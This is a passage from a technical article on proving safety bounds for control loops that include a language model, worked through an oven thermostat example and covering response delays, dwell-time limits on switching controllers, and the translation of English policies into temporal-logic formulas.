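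This means the oven is stable but not necessarily safe, though an engineer can lower the bound by changing the hardware. With a weaker heater that adds 1.65 degrees per step instead of 2, the oven settles at 165 °C if the heater stays on. If it starts below 165 °C, it can never exceed the upper limit, whatever the model outputs. But warming from 20 to 140 °C takes 175 steps instead of 110. Staying above the lower limit of 135 °C still depends on the model, because no heater can warm the oven if the model leaves it off.

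If $a = 1$, the sum in the formula grows without bound and the claim fails. This may be true of the simulated box of Østensen and colleagues, whose equation has no heat loss, so a heater stuck on would keep warming it indefinitely. A tank with an inlet valve and no drain behaves the same way.

### A correct answer that arrives late

To get a tighter range under direct control, we have to assume something about the model's answers. Suppose the model executes the relay exactly, but each command takes effect $d$ steps after the reading that produced it. Let the oven heat up until it first reaches 160 °C. One step earlier it was still below 160, so it was more than 40 degrees short of 200. The heater stays on for that step and for $d$ more while the "off" command is on its way. Each of these $d+1$ steps multiplies the distance to 200 °C by 0.99. On the way down, the oven starts just above 140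 °C and keeps 99% of its temperature at each of $d+1$ steps. Once the relay is cycling, the temperature therefore stays within:

$$140 \times 0.99^{d+1} < T < 200 - 40 \times 0.99^{d+1}$$

| Delay $d$ in steps | Lowest possible temperature (°C) | Highest possible temperature (°C) | Within 135 to 165 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138.6 | 160.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 137.2 | 160.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 135.8 | 161.2 | Yes |
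| 3 | 134.5 | 161.6 | No |
| 10 | 125.3 | 164.2 | No |

The lower limit fails long before the upper one because the oven cools faster than it heats. At 150 °C it loses 1.5 degrees per step with the heater off and gains only 0.5 with the heater on. As $d$ grows, the range widens toward 0 to 200 °C, which holds for any commands.

The delay in this formula is the age of the reading used to compute the current command, which can exceed the model's response time. Suppose the program sends one request at a time and every answer takes $L$ steps. A command takes effect when its reading is $L$ steps old and stays in force for $L$ steps, until the next answer arrives. By the last of these steps, the reading is $2L-1$ steps old. The example oven therefore tolerates a model that always answers within one step, but not one that always takes two, because the age then reaches three.

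The same calculation covers missed answers, because each miss makes the reading one step older if the program keeps the previous command. With a normal delay of one step, a single miss is harmless, but two in a row can take the oven below 135 °C.

A proof therefore can't rely on the average response time. With 40-second steps, the example oven could cope with the 34-second average from the hardware run of Vyas and Mercangöz, but two consecutive answers at that run's maximum of 73 seconds would let the reading become three steps old, which could break the requirement. Few providers of remote models guarantee a maximum response time, so the program has to set its own deadline and treat any later answer as a miss. The proof then depends on a limit on consecutive misses.

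### When deviations grow by themselves

A late command matters far more if the plant moves away from its target without help, as a balancing robot does when it starts to tip. The simplest such plant is

$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad a > 0$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target and $x'$ its rate of change. Without control, the deviation doubles every $\ln 2 / a$ seconds. Proportional feedback pushes back in proportion to the latest available reading, which is $\tau$ seconds old, so $u(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$.

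To find out whether the deviation dies away, we try a solution of the form $e^{st}$. It fits the equation if

$$s = a - k e^{-s\tau}$$

and the loop is stable only if every solution $s$, including the complex ones, has a negative real part. If the gain $k$ is less than $a$, the push is too weak and there is a positive solution. At $k = a$, one solution is exactly $s = 0$. For a slightly larger gain, that solution moves to approximately

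$$s \approx -\frac{k-a}{1-a\tau}$$

This is negative if $a\tau$ is below 1 and positive if $a\tau$ is above 1. When $a\tau$ is 1 or more, raising the gain further doesn't help, because the late corrections cause growing oscillations. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilize the plant only if $a\tau < 1$.

If a deviation doubles every 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 1.386 per second and the delay must be under about 0.72 seconds. In general, the limit is 1.44 doubling times. Designing close to this limit would be unwise, because the range of workable gains shrinks to nothing as the delay approaches it. At a delay of 0.36 seconds, the gain can be anywhere from $a$ to about 2.5 times $a$. At 0.65 seconds, it must be between $a$ and 1.17 times $a$, so a small error in the engineer's estimate of $a$ could cause a loss of control.

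The calculation also assumes that the command changes continuously, just $\tau$ seconds late. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next request updates the command only once per response time. Let $g$ be the factor by which an uncontrolled deviation grows during one response time, and let $c$ combine the gain with the effect of holding the command. Successive readings then follow

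$$x_{j+1} = g\,x_j - c\,x_{j-1}$$

The readings shrink toward zero only if $c < 1$ and $g < 1 + c$, so $g$ must be below 2. This means a deviation must not double before the next answer arrives, and the limit falls from 0.72 seconds to 0.5. A model as slow as the heat-pump supervisor of Demirel and colleagues, which takes up to 3.3 seconds per decision, could control a plant this way only if deviations took longer than that to double.

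In theory, a controller can tolerate longer delays if it uses the plant equation to predict the state at the moment its command takes effect. But it can't do anything about a disturbance that arrives during the delay. If deviations double every half second and the delay is two seconds, the deviation caused by an unforeseen push grows sixteenfold before any correction begins.

Lag can also destabilize a plant that settles by itself. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a controller makes a damped system follow its target almost perfectly. Adding a slow actuator between the two, with the control law unchanged, makes the loop unstable. This doesn't contradict the bound for self-settling plants, because the commands in the example can grow without limit. With a real actuator, the plant would swing back and forth between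 the actuator's limits, so its motion would be bounded but the plant would not be under control.

### Switching among certified controllers

A language model that only selects controllers can leave the fast corrections to code. What remains to prove is that its choices do no harm. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, provide a suitable argument. They assume that, under each controller in the set, the deviation $t$ steps after a start satisfies:

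$$|x(t)| \le \kappa \rho^t |x(0)| + \beta W$$

Here $\rho$ is less than 1 and sets how fast the starting deviation fades. The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and allows the deviation to grow temporarily before it decays. $W$ is the largest possible disturbance, and $\beta$ measures how strongly it affects the state. The same numbers must hold for every controller, with deviations measured from the same operating point.

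The factor $\kappa$ is a problem because it allows the deviation to increase temporarily before it decays. Each switch restarts the bound, so a model that switches at every step could accumulate these increases without ever reaching the decay. Nakamura and colleagues give an example with two states in which each of two controllers is stable alone, but alternating between them at every step can make the deviation grow by about 18% every two steps.

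The remedy is to enforce a dwell time of $\tau$ steps (here $\tau$ counts steps rather than seconds of delay). Over one dwell period, the deviation shrinks or grows by at most the factor $\kappa\rho^\tau$, plus the disturbance term. It is enough to make this factor less than 1:

$$\kappa \rho^\tau < 1 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \tau > \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 10.4, so the dwell time has to be at least 11 steps. After 11 steps the factor is 0.941. The deviations at the moments of switching then never exceed $|x(0)| + \beta W/(1-0.941)$. Between switches the deviation can rise again, by up to the factor $\kappa$, which gives a bound for all time:

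$$|x(t)| \le 3|x(0)| + 52.2\,\beta W$$

The bound is loose. A dwell time of 20 steps lowers the factor to 0.365 and the multiple of $\beta W$ from 52.2 to 5.7, but a wrong choice then stays in force for 20 steps. A dwell time of 10 steps would give a factor of 1.046, which is too high for this argument to show that the loop is stable, though it may still be stable.

Nakamura and colleagues enforce the dwell time with a small program that ignores all requests to switch until enough steps have passed. In their paper the requests come from a learning algorithm, but the proof covers any sequence of requests, so it would apply unchanged if a language model made them. The state would stay bounded even if the model chose at random or as badly as possible.

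In simulations with four controllers and a dwell time of seven steps, removing the dwell-time program made little difference to performance under ordinary changing costs. It led to much larger deviations when the cost sequence encouraged frequent switching between the two incompatible controllers. An engineer who tested a language model only under ordinary conditions could therefore miss the problem.

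A slow model may satisfy the dwell time without enforcement because it can't answer more often. But the fallback is also a controller, so switching to it counts as a switch. In the heat-pump experiment, the PPO controller took over for a single step whenever the model's output was invalid, which caused two switches in quick succession that the dwell-time argument doesn't cover. Keeping the current controller when the model gives no valid answer would avoid this. The argument also doesn't cover the experiment's weighted mode, because a blend of two certified controllers needs its own certificate.

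### Treating wrong answers as a disturbance

When a model sets parameters for a conventional controller, its answers can be slightly wrong as well as late or missing. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) proposes analyzing these faults with networked control theory, which deals with feedback over unreliable communication links. The survey favors a design in which the model is a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits, while a certified controller handles the fast feedback.

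In this scheme, response time corresponds to a delay on the link. A timeout or failed call corresponds to a lost data packet, after which the controller keeps using the last parameter it received. A service outage causes many losses in a row, so a model in which losses cluster is more realistic than one that treats them as independent random events, as engineers often do. Token output corresponds to *quantization*, the rounding of a continuous value to a limited set. If the prompt allows only whole numbers, the ideal set-point of 151.4 °C becomes 151. A plausible but wrong answer corresponds to a bounded disturbance. Wrong answers need separate treatment from lost packets because the controller can detect a missing packet but acts on a wrong answer as if it were right.

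Du and Chan write the model's parameter as the ideal value plus an error. If the controller's command changes at most in proportion to the parameter, a limited parameter error causes a limited command error. If the loop is also input-to-state stable, the state stays within a limited distance of where it should be. A one-line plant shows how the numbers work out:

$$x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + e(k), \qquad |e(k)| \le E$$

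Here $x$ is the deviation and $e$ is the effect of the model's error at each step. The same sum as for the self-settling plant gives $|x(k)| \le 0.9^k|x(0)| + 10E$. If a wrong answer can shift the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees per step, the long-run deviation is at most 2 degrees.

The factor of 10 applies when every error has the full size and the same sign. Independent errors that average to zero partly cancel, so the typical deviation is only about 2.3 times the typical error. A model that misreads the same instruction at every step is much closer to the first case. Measuring only its average error size would miss most of this difference.

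Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem, because each application has to supply its own assumptions. Proportionality is one assumption that can fail. A relay's command jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so at a reading of 159.9 °C an error of 0.2 degrees in the threshold can reverse the command. The survey's parameters also include mode indices, numbers that select an operating mode, and choosing the wrong mode can't be treated as a small error. For relays and for choices among modes or controllers, the range check and the dwell time are better starting points.

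The error bound itself is a more serious weakness. Du and Chan assume that errors larger than a given size are improbable, but they can still occur. Suppose an error exceeds $E$ in 1 of 10,000 decisions and the model makes one decision a minute. A week has 10,080 minutes, so we should expect about one such error a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is nearly two in three. The formula with $10E$ doesn't apply after such an error, and we can't tell from the probability alone how large the error might be.

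Correlated errors are worse than isolated ones. Let $M$ be the size of a large error. A single error adds $M$ to the deviation, which then decays by 10% per step. Ten such errors in a row, all in the same direction, push the deviation to about $6.5M$. One run of ten every ten weeks has the same average error rate as one isolated error a week, so a test that reports only the rate can't distinguish them. Such runs are plausible because a model tends to repeat its errors.

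In principle, a range check is enough to get a hard bound. If the ideal parameter lies in a permitted range and the program rejects everything outside it, the error can't exceed the width of the range on any step. The engineer can then calculate $E$ from that width. The bound will usually be much looser than the model's typical accuracy would suggest, because it has to cover the worst answer the program accepts.

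### When parameters and controllers change together

The range check and the dwell time each deal with one kind of authority, but a model may have several at once. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) distinguish five levels of authority by what an AI system may change while the plant is running. Each level includes the powers of those below it.

| Level | What the system may change | Example for the oven |
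|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it applies a fixed policy | It follows the two-threshold rule |
| 2 | Parameters and its own memory | It moves the thresholds |
| 3 | The choice among existing controllers or tools | It replaces the relay with a PID controller |
| 4 | How the components connect | It inserts a filter between thermometer and relay |
| 5 | The goals and the design | It decides that 130 °C would be a better target |

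This ranking measures how much authority the language model has to change the controller, not how hard it is to prove that the controller works. A model that applies a fixed prompt and issues every heater command would be at level 1, provided it keeps no memory beyond the last command. Du and Chan, who rank designs by how much can be guaranteed, put a model that issues commands directly at the bottom. Both rankings suit their purposes, but a low level of authority is not evidence of safety.

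The main theorem of Eslami and Yu concerns levels 2 and 3 together. Each controller has a Lyapunov function $V$ that falls at a rate of at least $\gamma$ while the parameters stand still. Changing parameters can push $V$ up at a rate of at most $L_\theta\rho_\theta$, where $\rho_\theta$ is the fastest permitted parameter change and $L_\theta$ is the sensitivity of $V$ to it. (The paper writes $\rho$ for this speed, which has nothing to do with the decay factor in the dwell-time argument.) At a switch, the new controller's $V$ may be up to $\nu$ times the old one's. The plant's state converges exponentially to its target if

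$$\gamma > L_\theta\rho_\theta \quad \text{and} \quad \tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\rho_\theta}$$

where $\tau_a$ is the *average* dwell time. An average permits occasional quick switches as long as there are enough long gaps. The parameters must also stay within a closed, bounded set.

The proof is short. Between switches, $V$ shrinks at a net rate of $\gamma - L_\theta\rho_\theta$, and each switch multiplies it by at most $\nu$. The condition on $\tau_a$ ensures that the shrinking outweighs any increases at switches over a long period.

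The two powers interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 per minute and $\nu$ is 3, a system that never changes its parameters needs an average dwell time of more than 5.5 minutes. This threshold rises to 11 minutes if parameter changes use up half of $\gamma$, and to 22 minutes if they use up three quarters. If they use up all of it, no average dwell time satisfies the theorem. An engineer who tested parameter changes and switching separately, each at its own limit, would not see this interaction.

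Eslami and Yu find a similar trade-off for delay. Delays from sensing, inference and calls to other tools add up and reduce the net rate at which $V$ falls, so a slower model has to switch less often. They describe all of these effects as drawing on one "stability budget".

A further theorem combines parameter changes, switching, delay, rewiring and design changes. As printed, its assumptions can all hold only if the parameters are zero, because the Lyapunov function must be positive whenever the parameters are nonzero but must also decay toward zero while they stay constant. The idea of a shared budget may still work if the assumptions are repaired, but the combined theorem can't yet be used to certify a real system.

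The paper also shows how to obtain a dwell time from hysteresis. If a switching rule has a gap between its two thresholds, the time between switches is at least the width of the gap divided by the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can cross it. In the oven example, the thresholds are 20 degrees apart and the oven loses at most about 1.6 degrees per step between them, so at least 13 steps must pass between switches, and the true minimum in its cycle is 14.

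In the first of two simulations, a small language model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, wrote the rule for choosing between two stable controllers. The rule switches at a single threshold of 0.55 on one of the plant's two states, with no hysteresis, meaning no gap between the points for switching one way and switching back. Eslami and Yu report rapid switching around the threshold and unstable behavior. Their printed equations don't reproduce this, because the state crosses 0.55 once and then settles toward zero. The printed formula for one controller lacks the term needed to drive the output to 1, as intended. With that term, the controller would aim for a state of about 0.57, just above the threshold, which would explain the rapid switching. But the state would then stay near 0.55 rather than grow without bound. The simulation is therefore a good reason to be wary of rules without hysteresis,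 but weaker evidence that such a rule makes a plant unstable.

The other simulation switches between direct feedback and a longer pipeline that first estimates the plant's state. The state grew much more when each arrangement stayed active for eight steps than when they alternated at every step. One might expect the opposite from the dwell-time argument. The likely reason is that the longer pipeline is unstable by itself, so using it for longer does more harm. A minimum dwell time helps only if every option on the list has its own proof of stability.

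Eslami and Yu acknowledge that quantities such as $L_\theta$ may be hard to establish for a language model and that their analysis leaves out misunderstandings of language. They suggest having the model propose changes and a conventional program reject those that are too fast or too frequent. The engineer then chooses $\rho_\theta$ and $\tau_a$ instead of estimating them from the model's behavior. The remaining quantities describe the plant and its controllers, for which established methods exist.

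### Proofs for a model that issues commands directly

Du and Chan report finding almost no Lyapunov or input-to-state analyses of loops that contain a language model, and no published proof that covers a language model issuing commands directly. Some papers combine language models with Lyapunov functions, but their proofs do not cover that case.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, had a language model write a correction formula for an existing controller, so that an unfamiliar robot would behave like a well-understood one. The formula adds fixed multiples of the position error, the velocity error and the accumulated error. The Lyapunov analysis applies to this formula. The model takes no part in the control loop between revisions, so the proof covers a controller that the model wrote, not a model executing a control policy.

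Even for the formula, the analysis shows less than the "regionally asymptotic stability" that the paper claims. With $e_1$ for the position error and $e_2$ for the velocity error, the Lyapunov function provably falls when $e_2$ is positive and $1.02e_1 + e_2$ is above 15, or when $e_2$ is negative and the sum is below −15. Neither condition holds when $e_1$ is −100 and $e_2$ is 1, even though the position error is large. The calculation also leaves out the accumulated error and fixes the actuator's strength at 1, although in one of the test systems it varies between 0 and 4. At 0, the correction has no effect. The paper's good results on a pneumatic arm and a humanoid robot are evidence of performance, but they don't fill these gaps in the stability analysis.

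In *Never Too Rigid to Reach* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o is even further from the commands. A small neural network learns to adjust the controller of a simulated robot arm. During training, GPT-4o labels behavior as rigid, unsafe or inefficient, and the program lowers the reward accordingly. The Lyapunov function is another neural network, and training encourages its value to fall on average. The paper refers to guaranteed stability but doesn't prove that this value falls in every state the arm can reach.

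For a plant as simple as the example oven, it is possible to write down what a proof of direct control would need. Assume that the oven follows its equation, that readings are exact, and that no command relies on a reading more than one step old. Two further conditions then keep the oven within 135 to 165 °C once it has entered the inner band:

- at every reading of 137.8 °C or below, the model outputs 1;
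- at every reading of 164.2 °C or above, the model outputs 0.

The heater is on only if the reading behind that command was below 164.2 °C, and two steps of heating from there leave the oven below 164.92 °C. When the heater is off, the oven cools, so the upper limit holds. The lower limit holds similarly, because two steps of cooling from above 137.8 °C leave the oven above 135.05 °C. Neither limit depends on what the model outputs at readings between 137.8 °C and 164.2 °C. If the model outputs 1 at every reading below 140 °C, the oven is also guaranteed to reach the inner band from a cold start.

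These conditions are weaker than exact execution of the relay, because the model could misplace either threshold by 2 degrees and still keep the oven within its limits. But they allow no exceptions at the readings they cover, and neither a high rate of agreement with the relay nor a rule that the model never errs twice in a row can replace them. For example, a model could follow that rule and still get every second command wrong whenever the oven is below 140 °C. The heater would then be on only half the time, and the oven would cool toward 100 °C.

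## Turning the English policy into a formal rule

Every bound calculated for the oven so far depends on an equation, but the model's prompt contains an English sentence. Someone has to translate the sentence into the equation, and none of the later proofs will reveal a mistake in that translation.

People tend to use "the rule" for the written policy, the reference rule, the executed policy and the requirement. Any one proof relates only two of these. For example, the calculation that bounded the oven temperature between 138.6 and 160.4 °C related the reference rule to the requirement. It would still be correct if the model ignored its prompt, or if whoever wrote the policy had meant something other than the reference rule.

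An engineer therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether the reference rule means what the author of the English policy meant. No proof can settle this, because a proof needs two formal objects and the author's intention isn't one. The second is whether the model executes the rule, which requires evidence from the model's actual answers. The third is whether the rule meets the requirement on this plant. That question is mathematical, and the methods of the previous section apply to it.

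The requirement usually starts out as English too, so the question about meaning applies to both the requirement and the policy. Most of the research described below is about translating requirements rather than control rules. In some of it, a program constructs the controller from the translated requirement, so no one writes a control rule.

### Five choices hidden in one sentence

The written policy for the oven is to turn the heater on at or below 140 °C, turn it off at or above 160 °C, and otherwise keep the last action. This is more careful than most operators would be, but it still leaves a lot unspecified.

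Rewording the policy as "On below 140, off above 160, in between keep the last action" seems to change the rule at the end points, because "in between" now includes 140 and 160. With readings to a tenth of a degree, the two versions give different commands for 2 of the 4,002 combinations of temperature and last command (140.0 with the heater off and 160.0 with the heater on), and the effect on the oven is negligible.

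End points can matter more in the requirement. The weaker heater from the previous section can never take the oven above 165 °C, but if it stays on long enough, a thermometer that rounds to a tenth will show 165.0. That reading satisfies "never above 165" and violates "always below 165". *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn household rules into machine-readable ones. In one example, "only between 18:00 and 20:00" becomes a condition that includes both end points, and the paper doesn't comment on the choice. The paper also describes a hypothetical parent who believes that a smart lock refuses guests "after 10 PM", a phrase that gives no end time. The lock refuses them only until midnight, so it would let a guest in at 2 AM.

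"Keep the last action" has no meaning at the first step, when there is no last action. This is harmless if the oven starts cold, because the policy turns the heater on anyway. But after a restart at 150 °C, the model has to output a command, and the policy doesn't specify which one. Although either command is safe for this oven, the reference rule has to specify one. Otherwise, a comparison between the model and the rule will count errors where the model hasn't violated the policy.

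The same phrase is ambiguous after an override. Suppose the oven is heating and an operator switches the heater off at 155 °C for one step. The model's last command was 1 (on), but the heater's last action was 0 (off). If the program stores the command, the heater comes back on at the next step, but if it stores the action, the heater stays off until the oven cools to 140 °C, 11 steps after the override began. An operator who stepped in because something looked wrong would probably prefer that the heater stay off.

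The word "otherwise" also covers missing readings, which the policy's author probably didn't have in mind. A missing reading is neither at or below 140 °C nor at or above 160 °C, so the policy, read literally, keeps the last action. Code often does the same by accident, because comparisons with a missing number come out false. If the thermometer fails at 150 °C while the oven is heating, the heater stays on and the oven passes 165 °C after 36 steps. Switching the heater off as soon as a reading is missing protects the upper limit, but if the thermometer fails while the oven is cooling just above 140 °C, the oven drops below 135 °C within four steps. Since no default protects both limits for long, a sensible compromise is to keep the last action for up to two missing readings, which the delay calculation in the previous section allows, and then switch the heater off.

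Finally, the policy uses °C, but the program may pass on a bare number from a thermometer that measures in Fahrenheit. A coded relay would then hold the oven between 140 and 160 °F, or about 60 to 71 °C. If the oven started cold, it would never enter the 140 to 160 °C band, so the safety part of the requirement would hold trivially and only the liveness part would fail.

With these choices made, the reference rule is longer than the three lines it started with. Let $y(k)$ be the reading in °C, $m(k)$ the number of readings missing in a row up to step $k$, and $h(k-1)$ what the heater actually did at the previous step, with $h(-1) = 0$ at start-up:

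$$u(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(k) \le 140 \\ 0 & \text{if } y(k) \ge 160 \\ h(k-1) & \text{if } 140 < y(k) < 160 \\ h(k-1) & \text{if } y(k) \text{ is missing and } m(k) \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } y(k) \text{ is missing and } m(k) > 2 \end{cases}$$

A solver such as Z3 can check whether each input matches exactly one line. A policy of "on at or below 150, off at or above 150" would fail this check, because both commands apply at 150.

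The decisions must also go into the prompt, because the model receives the English and not the equation. If only the equation specifies how to handle a missing reading, the model is following a different policy from the reference rule.

The requirement needs the same treatment. Temporal logic usually abbreviates "always" as $G$, "eventually" as $F$, "at the next step" as $X$ and "until" as $U$. As before, $B$ stands for a temperature from 140 to 160 °C and $W$ for one from 135 to 165 °C. Let $D$ mean that the last three readings are all missing. For starts at 20 °C or above, the requirement becomes:

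$$F_{\le 112}\,(B \vee D) \;\wedge\; G\big(B \rightarrow (G\,W \vee (W\,U\,D))\big)$$

The formula means that within 112 steps, either the oven reaches the inner band or the thermometer fails. Once the oven is in the inner band, it stays within the outer band at least until the thermometer fails. The deadline is two steps later than the 110 calculated earlier because two missing readings at start-up now leave the heater off for two steps. A complete version would also need an exception for operator overrides.

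### Translating a sentence piece by piece

Few people who write control policies can write formulas like that one, so researchers have had language models do the translation. The difficulty shows up in very short sentences. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, give the example "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." For the oven, let $H$ mean that the reading is at or above 160 °C and $O$ that the heater is off. There are at least four ways to complete the formula "always, if $H$, then ...":

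| Formula | Meaning | Longest delay with which the relay satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| $O \vee XO$ | Off now or at the next step | 1 step |
| $XXO$ | Off exactly two steps from now | 2 steps |
| $XO \wedge XXO$ | Off at both of the next two steps | 1 step |
| $O \vee XO \vee XXO$ | Off now or at one of the next two steps | 2 steps |

The expert who wrote the sentence meant "now or at the next step", but the tool translated it as "exactly two steps from now". A relay with a two-step delay keeps the example oven between 135 and 165 °C, but whether it also meets the sentence's requirement depends on the translation.

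The tool's prompt explains the temporal operators and gives two worked examples. The model returns a short explanation, a list that pairs phrases from the English sentence with pieces of formula, and the complete formula. The program queries the model several times and shows the most frequent answer, with the share of responses that gave it as a confidence score. The user can add, delete or correct any pair, and the corrected pairs go into the next prompt. This repeats until the user approves the formula. In the example above, changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" was enough to fix the whole formula.

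Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and received 36, at least 9 of them ambiguous. Codex, a code-writing model from 2022, translated 16 correctly on the first attempt (44.4%). With up to three rounds of corrections per sentence, the total rose to 31 (86.1%). In one early mistake, Codex translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as "a and b always hold". The same mistake would turn the oven's rule for hot readings into a requirement that the oven always be hot and the heater always be off.

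The 86.1% figure shows that someone who knows the right answer can steer the tool to it in a few steps, which is useful. It doesn't show whether an oven operator would notice a wrong answer, because the researchers seem to have made the corrections themselves, and they knew which formula each expert intended. The experts' formulas are also open to doubt. In temporal logic, "a releases b" means that b must hold up to and including the step at which a becomes true, but the printed formula is satisfied by a single step at which b holds and a doesn't. If b means that a door is locked and a means that a key is turned, the printed formula would let the door unlock after one step without the key.

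Fragments also become hard to manage as specifications grow. The sentences in that test averaged 10 words, while the hardware descriptions used by Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) averaged 449. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, they argue that checking a complete formula of that size can be as hard as writing it, and that judging sample runs of a complex formula isn't easy either.

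The tool SynthTL splits the text into a tree. A language model replaces phrases with placeholder symbols, so a long condition might become "if P, then Q at the next step". It then splits P and Q in the same way until the pieces are simple. A person accepts or rejects each split and each small formula, and an ordinary program assembles the complete formula from the approved pieces. A model checker then tests that formula against the hardware design. If the test fails, the checker identifies which pieces contributed to the failure.

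The reviewer saves work by judging small pieces of the translation instead of whole formulas. If each of 10 pieces has two possible splits and two possible formulas per split, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, complete translations, but a person has to make only around 40 judgements. The controller in a widely used Arm standard for connecting the parts of a chip had about $7 \times 10^{16}$ candidate translations. The reviewer checked 96 pieces and corrected 18 formulas and 11 splits to reach a correct translation with 56 pieces.

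Using the model checker to choose among translations can hide a real fault, though. If a person has accepted several readings as reasonable, the search looks for one that holds on the design. Suppose the expert meant "off now or at the next step", but the oven's relay has a two-step delay and the reviewer accepts all four readings in the table. The search would reject the expert's reading because the relay violates it, select one that the relay satisfies, and so miss the fault. Human judgement on each piece is therefore more important, because the checker only determines which readings are true of the design.

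Newer models still have this problem. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate requirements for a simulated vehicle that moves among colored regions into formulas. One such requirement was to stay in the green region until reaching the yellow one. In a trial with 40 requirements and ten answers to each, 98.5% of the answers were valid formulas, but only 46% meant the same as the reference formula. The sample was small and covered only one model, so other models may well do better. A schema check has the same limitation, since it can show that a heater command is valid without showing that it is correct.

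### A statistical bound on issuing the wrong controller

If some translation errors are unavoidable, it would be useful to know how often they lead to a bad controller. Bayat and Jungers propose a method that either constructs a controller from an English requirement or returns none, and they bound this probability.

A translation can be wrong and still be safe to use if the translated formula *implies* the intended one, meaning that every run that satisfies the translated formula also satisfies the intended one. A stricter formula is more likely to do so. For example, if an author wants the oven to stay within 135 to 165 °C and the translation requires 140 to 160 °C, every controller that satisfies the translation also keeps the oven within the intended range.

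The method therefore asks the model for ten translations of the same requirement, using a setting that makes the answers vary. It discards any that are invalid, use unknown symbols or contradict themselves. It then groups the remaining formulas by meaning, putting two together if exactly the same runs satisfy them, and ranks the groups by size. It joins one formula from each of the top $k$ groups with "and". A program then tries to construct a controller for the combined formula, using a finite approximation of the vehicle. If it can't find one, the method abstains.

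Suppose six of ten answers to the oven sentence are "off exactly two steps from now", three are "off now or at the next step", and one is invalid. With $k = 1$, the method uses only the majority reading, which doesn't imply what the expert meant. With $k = 2$, the controller must satisfy both readings, so it does what the expert meant.

A larger $k$ is more cautious but makes it harder to find a controller. The method picks $k$ by *calibration*, using a set of $n$ requirements whose intended formulas are known. For each $k$, let $E_k$ be the number of calibration cases in which the method would issue a controller although the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one. With $\alpha$ for the risk that the user is willing to accept, the method takes the smallest $k$ for which

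$$\frac{E_k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

and abstains on everything if no $k$ qualifies. The extra 1 treats the next, unseen requirement as if it were an error. The argument also needs $E_k$ never to rise as $k$ grows. That is true here because adding a formula either makes the requirement stricter or stops the method from issuing a controller. The resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{the method issues a controller and it violates the intention}) \le \alpha$$

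The experiment used 4,736 English requirements that express 1,126 different formulas. Bayat and Jungers calibrated on 300 formulas and tested on the other 826. When a formula had several English versions, they averaged over the versions, so $E_k$ needn't be a whole number. In the last two columns below, a controller counts as wrong if the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one, which slightly overstates how many controllers violate the intended formula.

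| Accepted risk $\alpha$ | Abstained | Issued and wrong, share of all requirements | Wrong, share of issued controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | none issued |
| 0.15 | 15.5% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 13.7% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 22.9% | 25.6% |
| One translation, no guarantee | 11.5% | 22.7% | 25.6% |

At a risk limit of 10%, no value of $k$ met the requirement of at most 29 errors in the 300 calibration cases, so the method issued no controllers and the guarantee held trivially. At 15%, the calibration chose $k = 3$, and the method did much better than a single translation while issuing almost as many controllers.

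The last column is my reason for caution about reading $\alpha$ as the chance that a given controller is wrong.

The bound limits the probability that the method both issues a controller and gets it wrong, so the error rate among issued controllers can exceed $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.15$, 16% of the issued controllers were wrong. The gap could be much larger if a method issued controllers for only 20% of requirements, because three quarters of those controllers could then be wrong without breaking a 15% bound.

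Users also can't assume that the method abstained because a requirement's meaning was in doubt. Even with the correct formulas, the program found controllers for only 88.1% of the benchmark, because some requirements were impossible and others took too much computation. Most of the abstentions at $\alpha = 0.15$ therefore probably have other causes. When the translations disagree, the method usually combines them and continues, and it never asks the policy's author which one is right.

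The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration requirements and the new one must behave as if they had been shuffled together and the new one drawn at random. The experiment satisfies this because the researchers split one benchmark at random. In a factory, the assumption could fail if a new operator writes differently, the provider updates the model, or the instructions change from routine to emergency ones, and the formula would not show that it had failed. The bound is also an average over requirements, so the risk for a particularly ambiguous sentence can be much higher than $\alpha$.

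Strict bounds also need a lot of data. Even if the model made no errors during calibration, $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$ requires at least 99 examples for a risk of 1% and 999 for 0.1%, each with a formula that someone has verified. For one oven, having an engineer write the requirement would be quicker.

In the experiment, Bayat and Jungers manually add to every translated formula the rule that the vehicle must never hit an obstacle, so a bad translation can send the vehicle to the wrong region but not into an obstacle. An engineer can do the same with the oven's 165 °C limit and have the language model translate only the less critical requirements.

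### A proof against a specification that a model wrote

A language model can also write the proof. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) take policy documents like those that customer-service agents follow and turn each rule into a small program that checks an agent's actions during operation. To make these checkers trustworthy, they use Lean, a programming language that also verifies mathematical proofs.

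For each rule, the model writes a formal specification, a function that returns true or false, and a proof that the function returns true exactly when the specification holds. One example is the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card. Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. If Lean rejects it, the model can use the error message to try again. A person no longer has to read the function's code, but still has to compare the specification with the English policy.

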